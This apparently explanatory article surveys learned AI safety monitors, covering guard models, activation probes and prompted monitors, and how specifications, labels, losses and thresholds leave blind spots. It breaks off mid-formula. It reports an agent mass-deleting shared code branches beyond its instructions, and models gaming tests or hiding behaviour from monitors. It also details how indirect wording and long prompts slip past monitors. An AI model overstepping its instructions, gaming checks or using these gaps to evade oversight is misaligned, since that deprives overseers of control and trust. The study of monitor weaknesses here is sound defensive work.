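# What learned safety monitors miss, and how their training objectives are specified and overseen

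## What is a learned safety monitor, and what is it trained to do?

A learned safety monitor is a model that reads the inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity of another AI system, called the monitored model, and flags what it judges unsafe. Companies that run large language models use monitors to catch users who want dangerous help, for instance with a cyberattack, and increasingly to catch the model itself doing something nobody asked for. A fixed list of forbidden words or commands can catch a few of these cases. A learned monitor gets its definition of "unsafe" from examples or written instructions and can apply it to cases its developers never saw. Developers use learned monitors for this ability, but it also causes errors, because any gaps in what the monitor learned carry over to new cases.

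### Kinds of monitor

A guard model is a language model that classifies text, usually a user's request or the reply to it, as safe or unsafe. Most guards follow the pattern set by Meta's Llama Guard in 2023 and described in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). The guard receives the text and a list of hazard categories, then returns a verdict and any categories the text violates. Because the list is part of the input, an operator can replace it.

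Newer guards check the work of agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. The record of a run that the monitor receives is called a trace. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a guard to judge either a finished run or the run so far plus the agent's next proposed action, before that action executes. It also separates the presence of a risk from an unsafe outcome, since an agent may encounter something dangerous and handle it correctly. *BraveGuard* (2026) labels whole runs because an action's safety may depend on which files the agent opened earlier and what it sent over the network afterwards.

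An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input, rather than text. Activations are the long list of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because the monitored model produces the activations anyway, the only extra computation is running the probe. Their best probes came close to the accuracy of full language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

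A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model with instructions on what to look for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a monitor for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and decides whether to block a command before it runs. Prompted models use far more compute per check than probes, so developers often combine the two. In the Gemini work, a probe settled the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8%, to a language model. The pair made fewer errors than either alone, though with wide error bars.

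Developers could also use any of these models during training, to score the outputs of the system being trained, with the scores used as reward. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "judge" for both jobs but sets different requirements for each. A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's errors. A monitor works mainly in deployment, on the rare or unfamiliar cases that training failed to fix, and it may be the last defence, so it must miss very little. If developers reward a model for not setting off the monitor, the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it, so Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor out of the training signal.

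### From a concern to a score

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions. In one example adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a code base, and the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a delete command. Using such an incident to build a monitor that stops the next one takes several steps, and information can be lost at each step.

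Developers who base a monitor's training on a log of past failures can miss some risks from the start, because a log holds only failures that have happened and that someone noticed. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: excess initiative, honest mistakes, instructions that an outsider planted in a file or web page, and goals of the model's own. It tuned the monitor to the first two because it had real examples of those. The monitor may well block a harmful command whatever the cause.

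Next someone writes a specification, a statement of what the monitor should flag and what it should let pass. Anthropic's has more than twenty rules for blocking, a narrow set of exceptions, and a consent rule under which anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise a mass deletion on the server. Writing the specification means deciding questions that the original worry left open, such as whether an approval from an hour ago covers a similar command now. If the specification leaves such a question out, the monitor will still treat those cases in some way, but one that nobody chose, and if it gives the wrong answer, the monitor will be wrong every time the question comes up.

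Developers using a prompted model can stop roughly at the specification and adjust its wording against test cases. To train a monitor, they must turn the specification into labelled examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) started with a broad concern about conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They had the language model GPT-4o write examples, but the first batch relied on particular words to signal high or low stakes, so a classifier could have learned to detect those words instead of the stakes. The researchers changed the procedure and removed examples in which words such as "trivial" gave away the stakes. They also had GPT-4o rate each example's stakes from 1 to 10, and discarded those rated 4 to 7 and any it rated without confidence.

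That filter produces clean labels but removes the cases near the boundary. It could easily drop a case like the branch deletion, where the request was vague and the command irreversible. McKenzie and colleagues filtered their test data in the same way, so their results describe performance on fairly clear cases. Labels can also leave out some of the judgement behind them. In *BraveGuard*, annotators give a risk category and a short reason for each run, but the guards in its experiments train only on the verdict, safe or unsafe.

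Training adjusts the monitor to reduce a loss function, which measures how far its scores are from the labels. Kramár and colleagues use cross-entropy, a standard loss that is small when the probe's score agrees with the label and grows steeply when the probe is confidently wrong. Plain cross-entropy gives every example equal weight, so the deletion of a stale branch counts as much as the deletion of a customer database, and a type of failure with three examples in a hundred thousand hardly affects the total.

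### Where to set the threshold

Most trained monitors produce a score and flag cases that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags; the rest are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also flags more harmless cases.

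Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor catches 90 of the harmful actions but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, so its precision is just under 1%, and a reviewer would have to check about 112 flags on average to find one harmful action. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

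Overall accuracy hides this. The monitor in the example is right about 99% of the time, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. For this reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against using accuracy and recommends reporting the share of failures caught at a stated false-positive rate.

Developers set thresholds strictly because harmful actions are rare. When Kramár and colleagues chose theirs, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They gave false alarms less weight than misses when the prompt was a harmless security question that resembled an attack, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set every monitor in the study to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. This rate is a common research convention,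 but by the arithmetic above, it would still overwhelm a review team where one action in ten thousand is harmful.

A stricter threshold for flagging lowers recall. At a 1% false-positive rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor in their comparison caught 55%. The probe caught substantially more at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, so its scores carried information about many of the cases it missed at 1%, which the stricter threshold discarded. McKenzie and colleagues consider the looser settings acceptable where a flag only triggers a closer look by a better monitor, but not where it directly affects a user.

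Anthropic's monitor works in two stages. The first is instructed to err towards blocking. It flagged 8.5% of harmless commands in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff, and missed 6.6% of a set of real overreaching actions. The second stage reasons through whatever the first has flagged. It reduced the false-positive rate to 0.4%, but the share of overreaching actions missed rose to 17%, because the second stage can remove flags but not add them. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

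### After the flag

Someone must decide what happens after a monitor flags an action. Shah and colleagues discuss shutting the monitored model down, sending the case for a detailed audit, and replacing the suspicious action with a safer one. More disruptive responses require a more precise monitor. In Claude Code, a blocked command goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for another way to do the task. The system stops and refers the matter to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption, but the monitor could also correctly stop the branch deletion without anyone examining why the agent tried it.

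Human reviewers also miss dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands one at a time. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these numbers to support its decision to make the monitor the default. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so engineers guarding a live database may well do better. These caveats do less to explain the decline within sessions, where testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. The testers reviewed every command, not just flagged ones, but people reviewing the flags from a monitor with 1% precision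 would see a similar proportion of harmless cases.

### Three sources of blind spots

A blind spot is a class of failures that a monitor misses systematically, unlike the chance misses that occur near the threshold. It can arise because the specification omits or misstates the failure, because training fails to teach the monitor to detect it, or because the monitor's input contains no evidence of it.

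A specification can leave out a failure, as Anthropic's design does. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without any check, because people can review those edits through version control. If an agent quietly weakened a test in the project, the monitor would not check the edit, however capable its model. A specification can also suit one purpose but not another. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested how well existing guards judge whether a whole exchange, request and response together, is safe. The guards' makers had trained them on other definitions, several of them to flag requests alone, and retraining on the new definition improved every guard.

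The Gemini probes are an unusually clear example of a failure in training. Two older designs, trained on short prompts, missed 10% and 14% of short attacks. When the researchers placed attacks inside very long prompts full of code, they missed 88% and 99%, although the definition of an attack was the same and the evidence was still in the input. Kramár and colleagues then trained a probe of the first design on long prompts as well, and it missed 1.3% of the long attacks, at 22 times the training cost. Prompted models have similar failures. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the dangerous act but accepted an earlier remark by the user as consent to it. The consent rule was in its instructions and the remark was in the trace, but the model did not reliably apply the rule to the remark.

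Training cannot make up for evidence that the monitor never receives. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, even the retrained guards had a precision of only 0.46 to 0.49 when they saw the request without the response, so more than half of the exchanges they would have blocked were safe. (They had trained on both parts, and a guard trained on requests alone might do somewhat better.) Anthropic removes the outputs of the agent's tools from what its monitor reads, because hostile text can arrive through them. As a result, when the agent names a job to cancel, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Isolation, which means running, training or managing the monitor separately from the monitored model, does not address a faulty specification, poor training or missing evidence.

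## How does the training objective decide what a monitor misses?

A training objective is a formula, so anyone can work out which score is optimal under it for a given input. These optimal scores show which failures a monitor will miss even when its training succeeds completely.

### What the expected loss rewards

Take a monitor that gives each input $x$ a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that an input like $x$ carries the label "unsafe" in the training data. The loss function charges one penalty, $\ell_1(s)$, when the label is "unsafe" and another, $\ell_0(s)$, when it is "safe". The expected loss on that input is the average of the two penalties, weighted by how often each label occurs:

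$$L(q, s) = q\,\ell_1(s) + (1-q)\,\ell_0(s)$$

The monitor's overall expected loss is the average of $L$ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in training. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) sets out the general theory of such losses.

For cross-entropy, the loss behind the Gemini probes, the penalties are $-\log s$ and $-\log(1-s)$. Differentiating with respect to the score gives

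$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \frac{s-q}{s(1-s)}$$

This derivative is negative when $s$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is smallest at $s = q$. If annotators marked 30 of 100 indistinguishable inputs unsafe, the score that minimizes the loss is 0.3 for all 100. Scoring them 0.9 instead would raise the average loss from 0.61 to 1.64, even if all 100 were dangerous.

Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. Squared error is also proper, so switching between the two doesn't change the ideal score. The choice still matters for a monitor that can't reach the ideal because it is too small or has too little data. Reid and Williamson show that a proper loss is a weighted mixture of the losses on yes-or-no decisions at different thresholds $c$, where the penalty is $c$ for a false alarm and $1-c$ for a miss. A developer who considers a miss 99 times as bad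 as a false alarm should therefore flag anything that scores above 0.01. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while cross-entropy puts about 25 times as much weight on a threshold of 0.01 as on one of 0.5. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) proposes a loss for a model with several uses that need different thresholds. It emphasises the plausible thresholds and keeps a minimum weight on all others.

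In this derivation, the ideal score depends on what annotators marked, which inputs the developers collected, and which inputs the monitor can tell apart, with no term for harm. A blind spot can come from any of these three factors, or from the threshold the developer then applies to the score.

### Wrong labels

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out what a classifier learns when the rate of labelling errors varies with the input. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that $x$ is unsafe. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that annotators mark an unsafe case safe, and $b(x)$ the chance that they mark a safe case unsafe. Then

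$$q(x) = (1-a(x))\,p(x) + b(x)\,(1-p(x))$$

and the monitor learns $q$ when its developers wanted $p$. Suppose annotators fail to recognise a particular kind of fraud and mark 60% of the examples safe. An input that is certainly this kind of fraud then has an ideal score of 0.4, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. Buying more labels from the same annotators would only make the 0.4 more precise.

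Errors that are equally likely in both directions do less damage. If annotators mislabel a share $f$ of some kind of input, safe and unsafe alike, and $f$ is below one half, Menon and colleagues prove that a threshold of 0.5 still gives the same verdicts as it would with clean labels. No other threshold has this guarantee. With $f$ at 20%, an input that is certain to be unsafe scores 0.8, so a developer who sets the threshold at 0.9 to limit false alarms will miss every unsafe input of that kind. The correct threshold for those inputs would be 0.74, but calculating it requires knowing $f$.

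This matters for how developers test their monitors. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), which presents the small guard model LeanGuard, notes that the people and models who label guard training data make mistakes. To test how sensitive a guard is to such mistakes, the paper flips each training label independently at a fixed rate. A guard that still performs well under this test can tolerate careless labelling. But flips spread evenly over all inputs are close to the mild case in the mathematics, and the test cannot show what happens when annotators share a misconception about one kind of input.

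Disputed labels seem to be common. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents another guard model, reviews 1,420 cases in which the guard disagreed with public safety benchmarks. It judges the benchmark's label wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the guard wrong in 648, and leaves 41 unresolved. The review applied the developers' own written rules, so some of the 731 are probably differences of policy rather than mistakes. It also covered only disagreements, so it could not find errors shared by the guard and the benchmark, which are the most likely to go unnoticed. These were test labels, but there is little reason to expect training labels to be much more accurate.

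### Inputs absent from training

The expected loss is an average over the inputs in the training data. An input that never occurs there has no weight, so the monitor could give it any score without changing the loss. The actual score depends on the monitor's architecture, its random starting point and what it learned from other inputs.

The long prompts that defeated the older Gemini probes are an example of this. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores over the prompt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attack tokens score 4, all others score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. A 100-token prompt with 50 attack tokens averages 1.5, so the probe flags it. If the same 50 tokens are in a 10,000-token prompt, the average is −0.975 and the probe misses the attack. A probe that used the highest token score would give both prompts a 4. The two designs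 can fit the labels equally well on short training prompts, so a developer can't use the training loss to choose between them.

Kramár and colleagues left long prompts out of most of their training to save compute, and tried to compensate with new probe designs. One uses the score of the highest-scoring token, and another uses the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens. They also found that probes trained on the same data from different random starting points varied enough to make it worth training many and selecting the best. One would expect this variation if the training data leaves much of a probe's behaviour undetermined.

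Changing the design can fix a gap only if someone has noticed it. A change in prompt length is easy to notice and describe. Kramár and colleagues report that their work does not fully address other changes, such as attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

### A surface feature in place of harm

Suppose the training data contains 6,050 requests, all correctly labelled. Some state their purpose bluntly and others use indirect wording. The monitor's only input is which kind of wording a request uses.

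| Wording | Harmful | Harmless | Ideal score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 50 | 5,000 | 0.01 | Pass |
| Blunt | 950 | 50 | 0.95 | Flag |

The monitor makes 100 errors, 50 misses and 50 false alarms, so it errs on 1.7% of cases. Its recall is 95% and its false-positive rate is 1%. It misses every harmful request that uses indirect wording, although it is excellent by most standards. Its scores are still accurate as probabilities, since it gives indirect requests a score of 1% and 1% of them are harmful. More training data in the same proportions would not change this. If the harmful requests in deployment were split evenly between direct and indirect wording, the same monitor's recall would drop to 50%.

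A real guard receives the whole text, so it could in principle learn to recognise harm from the meaning. But in this example, using wording alone cuts the cross-entropy loss by about 82% compared with a monitor that knows only the overall share of harmful requests, which leaves less to gain from learning the meaning. A large model with plenty of examples can still learn to use meaning, while a small probe may never do so. Experiments that vary how explicitly a request states its harmful aim can show how much a given monitor relies on meaning rather than wording.

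In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether activation probes had learned to detect harm or only features that accompany it. They trained the probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of seven language models (4 to 72 billion parameters) to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets. On two collections of harmful requests not used in training, they recognised between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. Larger models did not help, and one probe on a model with 70 billion parameters caught 0.5% of HarmBench.

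To find out what the probes had learned instead, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their sentence structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten requests. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions into a different sentence structure, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, which suggests that those datasets did not require the probes to learn anything more.

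The researchers trained each basic probe on a single harmful dataset and a single harmless one. The worst results probably arose because the harmful training examples were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, while the new harmful collections consist mostly of instructions. The probes may have relied on this difference in form, a shortcut that becomes much less useful when developers include harmless requests that resemble attacks, as the Gemini team did. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can score high on data from its training distribution after learning almost nothing about harm, but not that activations lack information about harm.

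Guards can also learn shortcuts from the way developers generate training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) audited WildGuardMix and GR-Train, two training sets for guards that judge a model's replies. Among replies to harmful requests, refusal phrases appear almost only with the label "unharmful". Developers often produce such replies with models that have already had safety training. Even if every label were correct, the association would still be misleading, because a guard can lower its loss by recognising the phrase without assessing the rest of the reply.

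### A cap on false alarms

Developers often decide how many false alarms they can tolerate and then look for the highest recall within that limit. This is the Neyman–Pearson problem, which Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, describe as minimising one kind of error under an upper bound on the other. For a monitor with a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$, it reads:

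$$\min\; P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{harmful}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless}) \le \alpha$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the rule that catches as many harmful cases as possible under a cap on false alarms. The rule flags an input if its likelihood ratio, which is its frequency among harmful cases divided by its frequency among harmless ones, exceeds a cut-off set by the cap. If many inputs share the ratio at the cut-off, the rule flags a random fraction of them. The ratio rises and falls with the probability of harm, so changing the cap changes how far down the ranking the monitor flags inputs, but not the ranking itself.

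In the wording example, blunt requests make up 95% of the harmful cases and 1% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 96. Indirect requests make up 5% of the harmful cases and 99% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 0.05. A 1% cap on the false-positive rate allows 50.5 false alarms among 5,050 harmless requests, and flagging every blunt request produces 50 of them. The remaining half a false alarm is enough to flag one in 10,000 indirect requests, so the mathematically optimal monitor catches 0.01% of the harmful ones. To catch half of them, it would need a false-positive rate above 50%.

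A monitor that responded to more than wording would do better, but it would still use up its allowed false alarms in the same order, starting with the failures that are easiest to tell apart from ordinary traffic. It may reach the limit before it gets to the failures that closely resemble a large amount of legitimate work. A monitor can systematically miss one kind of failure even when the labels are correct and the training data is complete, because catching that kind would cause too many false alarms.

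Developers don't know the true frequencies, so they have to estimate the false-positive rate from a sample. Rigollet and Tong guarantee that the true rate stays under the cap by aiming below it, with a margin that shrinks as the number of harmless examples grows. With a standard loss, two candidate classifiers and 95% confidence, a cap of 1% requires more than 1.4 million harmless examples before the adjusted target rises above zero. That is a worst-case bound, and measuring the rate of a finished monitor takes far fewer examples. With a sample of 10,000 harmless prompts, developers can estimate a rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points.

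Harmful prompts mislabeled as harmless make the cap on false positives stricter than the developer intended. Suppose a sample of 10,000 supposedly harmless prompts contains 50 harmful ones that annotators missed, and the monitor gives all 50 high scores. If the developer allows 100 flags on this sample, half of them will fall on the harmful prompts, and the threshold will have a true false-positive rate of about 0.5% instead of the intended 1%. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) corrects for such errors by estimating them as part of the fit, with a guarantee that holds as the sample becomes large.

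### Three things a monitor can be trained to detect

Developers use the label "unsafe" to mean different things. Guard models are most often trained to detect breaches of a written policy. The ideal score is then the probability that an annotator applying the policy would mark the text as a breach, so the guard will pass any harm that the policy permits or doesn't cover.

Mixing policies in the training data causes a further problem. If two equally large datasets label the same kind of request in opposite ways, the ideal score for that request is 0.5, which matches neither policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guards for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes adding a third label, "controversial", to address this. An operator can count that label as unsafe in a strict mode or as safe in a loose one. On most test sets, the better of the two modes outperformed a guard trained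 without the extra label, with large gains on two test sets whose annotation was unusually permissive. Picking the better mode for each test set somewhat overstates the new design's advantage, but the result is consistent with the idea that no single dividing line can satisfy policies that disagree.

A second approach is to train a monitor to detect departures from expected inputs. This requires only examples of normal operation, so the monitor could catch a failure that no one has seen before. But because it detects what is unusual rather than what is harmful, it may flag a request in a rare dialect, which is almost always harmless, and miss a routine-looking command that deletes the wrong database.

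Developers can also train a monitor to predict errors of the monitored model. The label is whether the model got a case wrong, so someone must know the right answer, and a new version of the model may need a new monitor. This target can conflict with the first. A model that gives accurate instructions for making a poison has made no factual error but has breached almost any policy. (Users' reactions can supply labels as well, in which case the target becomes whatever users notice and object to.)

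### The landing study

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three monitors with different targets on one task. The monitored model was a small image-recognition network that locates the runway in a picture taken from a landing aircraft. Two of the monitors look for departures from expected inputs. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the range for which the engineers designed the system. The second measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of these values was extreme in the training data. The third monitor looks for errors by reading the network's internal values for each runway the network detects and rejecting values outside the range that accompanied correct detections in training.

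The researchers ran all three on 2,212 synthetic images, of which the network got 20.2% wrong. They define safety gain as the share of all images that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. The last two columns show recall, which is safety gain divided by the share of images the network gets wrong, and the false-positive rate, which is availability cost divided by the share it gets right.

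| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since the gain from combining them is close to the sum of their separate gains. The last two columns suggest a less favourable reading. A monitor that rejected images at random would have a recall equal to its false-positive rate, and the first two monitors had recalls barely above their false-positive rates. The gains from monitors that rejected images at random and independently of each other would also nearly add up. Only the monitor aimed at errors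 was clearly better than chance at finding them. The operating-conditions monitor may still have done its own job perfectly, even though the network was right on 78% of the images that monitor rejected.

In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness, at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the operating-conditions monitor could not have detected the degradation, and the researchers did not test that monitor again. The image-properties monitor often caught every error, but mostly because it rejected every image. Under medium defocus blur, it rejected all the images, including the 58% that the network still got right. Under medium frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the errors, presumably because this kind of blur barely changes the four properties it measures.

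The error monitor did badly on noisy images. At the highest noise level, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught 6% of those errors while rejecting 46% of the images that the network got right. Dario and colleagues attribute the monitor's weakness on degraded images to its dependence on the network's internals, which the degradation also disturbs. Another possible cause is that the monitor examines only runways the network has detected, so it may have nothing to examine if noise makes the network miss the runway altogether.

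All three monitors were deliberately simple, and the researchers consider the false alarms too frequent for use in an aircraft. The percentages would not carry over to language models, but each monitor's failures would probably still depend on its target, because that dependence follows from what the monitor measures.

### Does training on known failures carry over to new ones?

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for monitors of language models. It has 3,010 cases in pairs, with one response to each task that contains misbehaviour and one that does not, so a monitor cannot score well merely by recognising suspicious tasks. The misbehaviour falls into three categories. Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and insecure code. Sycophancy and bias covers responses that adopt a wrong answer because of a hint in the prompt, such as a user's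 claim to be certain of it. Specification gaming covers responses that exploit a loophole in how the task is judged, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

The labels only approximate misbehaviour. A response is labelled sycophantic if its final answer matches the wrong answer in the hint, but a model could also reach that answer through an ordinary mistake. For harmful questions, the researchers used earlier annotators' preferences between two answers, and the less preferred answer is not always harmful. The specification gaming labels were checked more carefully, since two reviewers had to agree on each, but this requirement also removes ambiguous cases.

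Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open, using instructions alone. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Safety violations were the easiest to catch. Requiring monitors to quote evidence for a flag noticeably reduced misses of these violations but sharply increased false alarms. Monitors missed many cases of sycophancy and raised few false alarms, and requiring evidence helped little. The researchers suggest that a hint's influence is spread through the reasoning, which leaves no single passage to quote.

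They then assembled 153,581 training examples and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on the full set and separately on parts of it. Training on insecure code cut the miss rate for that failure from 59% to zero, with a false-positive rate of 3%, but the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophancy in question answering gave low miss rates in almost every category, but only because the monitor flagged 64% to 93% of harmless responses. After training on the full set, the monitor missed 70% of cases in a specification-gaming test that the researchers treat as unseen, up from 49% before any training.

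The expected loss may explain the rise. The insecure-code data labels every program without a security flaw "benign". Code that games a test usually has no security flaw, so its ideal score under these labels is low. Besides leaving out examples of such code, training probably taught the monitor to treat it as benign.

### What a 4B model can and cannot show

The comparison changes only the training data and keeps the model and test cases fixed. It shows, in one small model, that adding labelled failures of one kind can make a monitor miss more failures of another kind. A developer who fine-tunes a monitor on failures from an incident log therefore has reason to test it on kinds of failure that the log doesn't contain.

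The published miss rates do not establish whether training on the full dataset made the monitor worse at ranking gaming above honest work or only made its implicit threshold for flagging stricter. The monitor answers only yes or no, and Yang and colleagues did not study graded scores. Training on the full dataset also lowered false alarms overall, so a stricter threshold could explain some or all of the rise in the miss rate from 49% to 70%. In that case, a developer could recover much of the recall by moving the threshold. If the ranking itself got worse, only different training would help.

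Results from a model of this size also can't establish how larger monitors behave. A small model has less knowledge to apply to cases its training didn't cover, so it may rely more on surface features. The researchers also trained it for a single pass through the data, from one random seed, with a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Results varied even among models with 4 billion parameters. Without any extra training, the version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers missed markedly less than the version they fine-tuned. Repeating the experiment on a large reasoning model, with graded scores, would show whether the loss of recall on unseen failures is a general effect of narrow training or mostly a limitation of small monitors.

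## Why do monitors miss the harmful requests a model will answer?

In the invented example of 6,050 requests, a monitor that used only wording caught the blunt harmful requests and passed every indirect one. Karne looked for this pattern in real monitors and also asked whether the monitored model would have answered the request, which standard tests leave out. A missed request gives the user no harmful help if the model refuses it, but if the model is willing to answer, the monitor may be the only safeguard left.

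An operator can use flags on requests the model would refuse to find people who keep asking for dangerous help, so Karne goes a little too far in arguing that catching these requests adds nothing. But a recall figure that mixes answered and refused requests doesn't measure how much harm the monitor prevents.

### The same request at three levels of explicitness

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and used a language model to write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each. The three versions have the same aim and differ only in explicitness, meaning how directly they state it. Two language models checked that the rewrites kept the original intent, though one of them had also written the rewrites.

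Two human annotators reviewed 100 of these sets. They found the intent unchanged in 97% and 100% of them, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They reproduced the full order of explicitness in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% by chance. This is strong evidence that the indirect wording differs from the rest, but weak evidence of a difference between direct and blunt wording.

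The monitored model was Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Karne sampled eight replies to each version of a request and counted it as answered if at least one reply gave the help requested. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests (53%) when they were worded indirectly, 71 (11%) when they were worded directly and 12 (2%) when they were worded bluntly.

When Gemma refuses a bluntly worded request but answers a softer version, the answer often helps with the original harmful request. Karne took 344 such requests and graded the replies against the original request, to check whether the softer versions were just milder requests that the model was right to answer. Two automatic graders agreed that at least one reply was harmful for 297 of the 344 (86%). The human annotators, who reviewed about 200 replies each, judged that at least 97% gave usable help with the original request.

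### Recall on answered and refused requests

Karne tested four guard models and three monitors that use Gemma's activations. The linear probe uses only the last token of the request, while the attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Latent Guard measures whether a request's activations are closer to the average for 100 harmful prompts or for 100 harmless ones. Each monitor's threshold flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

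The table shows the results for indirect wording. AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests had a version that Gemma answered and the monitor missed.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Missed out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
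| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. The two shares are close overall for gpt-oss-safeguard, but when requests were worded directly, it caught 78% of the refused ones and 39% of the answered ones. Its scores are so tightly bunched near the maximum that some verdicts depend on numerical noise, so Karne ran it three times and used the majority verdict.

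All seven monitors flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. Llama Guard 3, for instance, flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones. Gemma answered fewer requests as the wording became blunter, so most of the requests it answered had the indirect wording that the monitors flagged least often.

The answered and refused groups contain different requests, so the gap could also arise if Gemma answers milder requests and the guards flag severe ones. Karne divided the requests into eight categories of harm, such as fraud and violence. With the four guards pooled, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Differences in topic therefore can't explain the whole gap, but differences in severity within a category might explain part of it.

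Loosening the threshold helped some monitors much more than others. At a 10% false-positive rate, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests, down from 177, while Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. Every monitor still caught a larger share of refused requests than of answered ones. Combining monitors helped little when the total false-positive rate stayed at 1%.

### Why AUROC hides the gap

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots a monitor's recall against its false-positive rate as the threshold moves. If $R(\alpha)$ is the recall at a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, then

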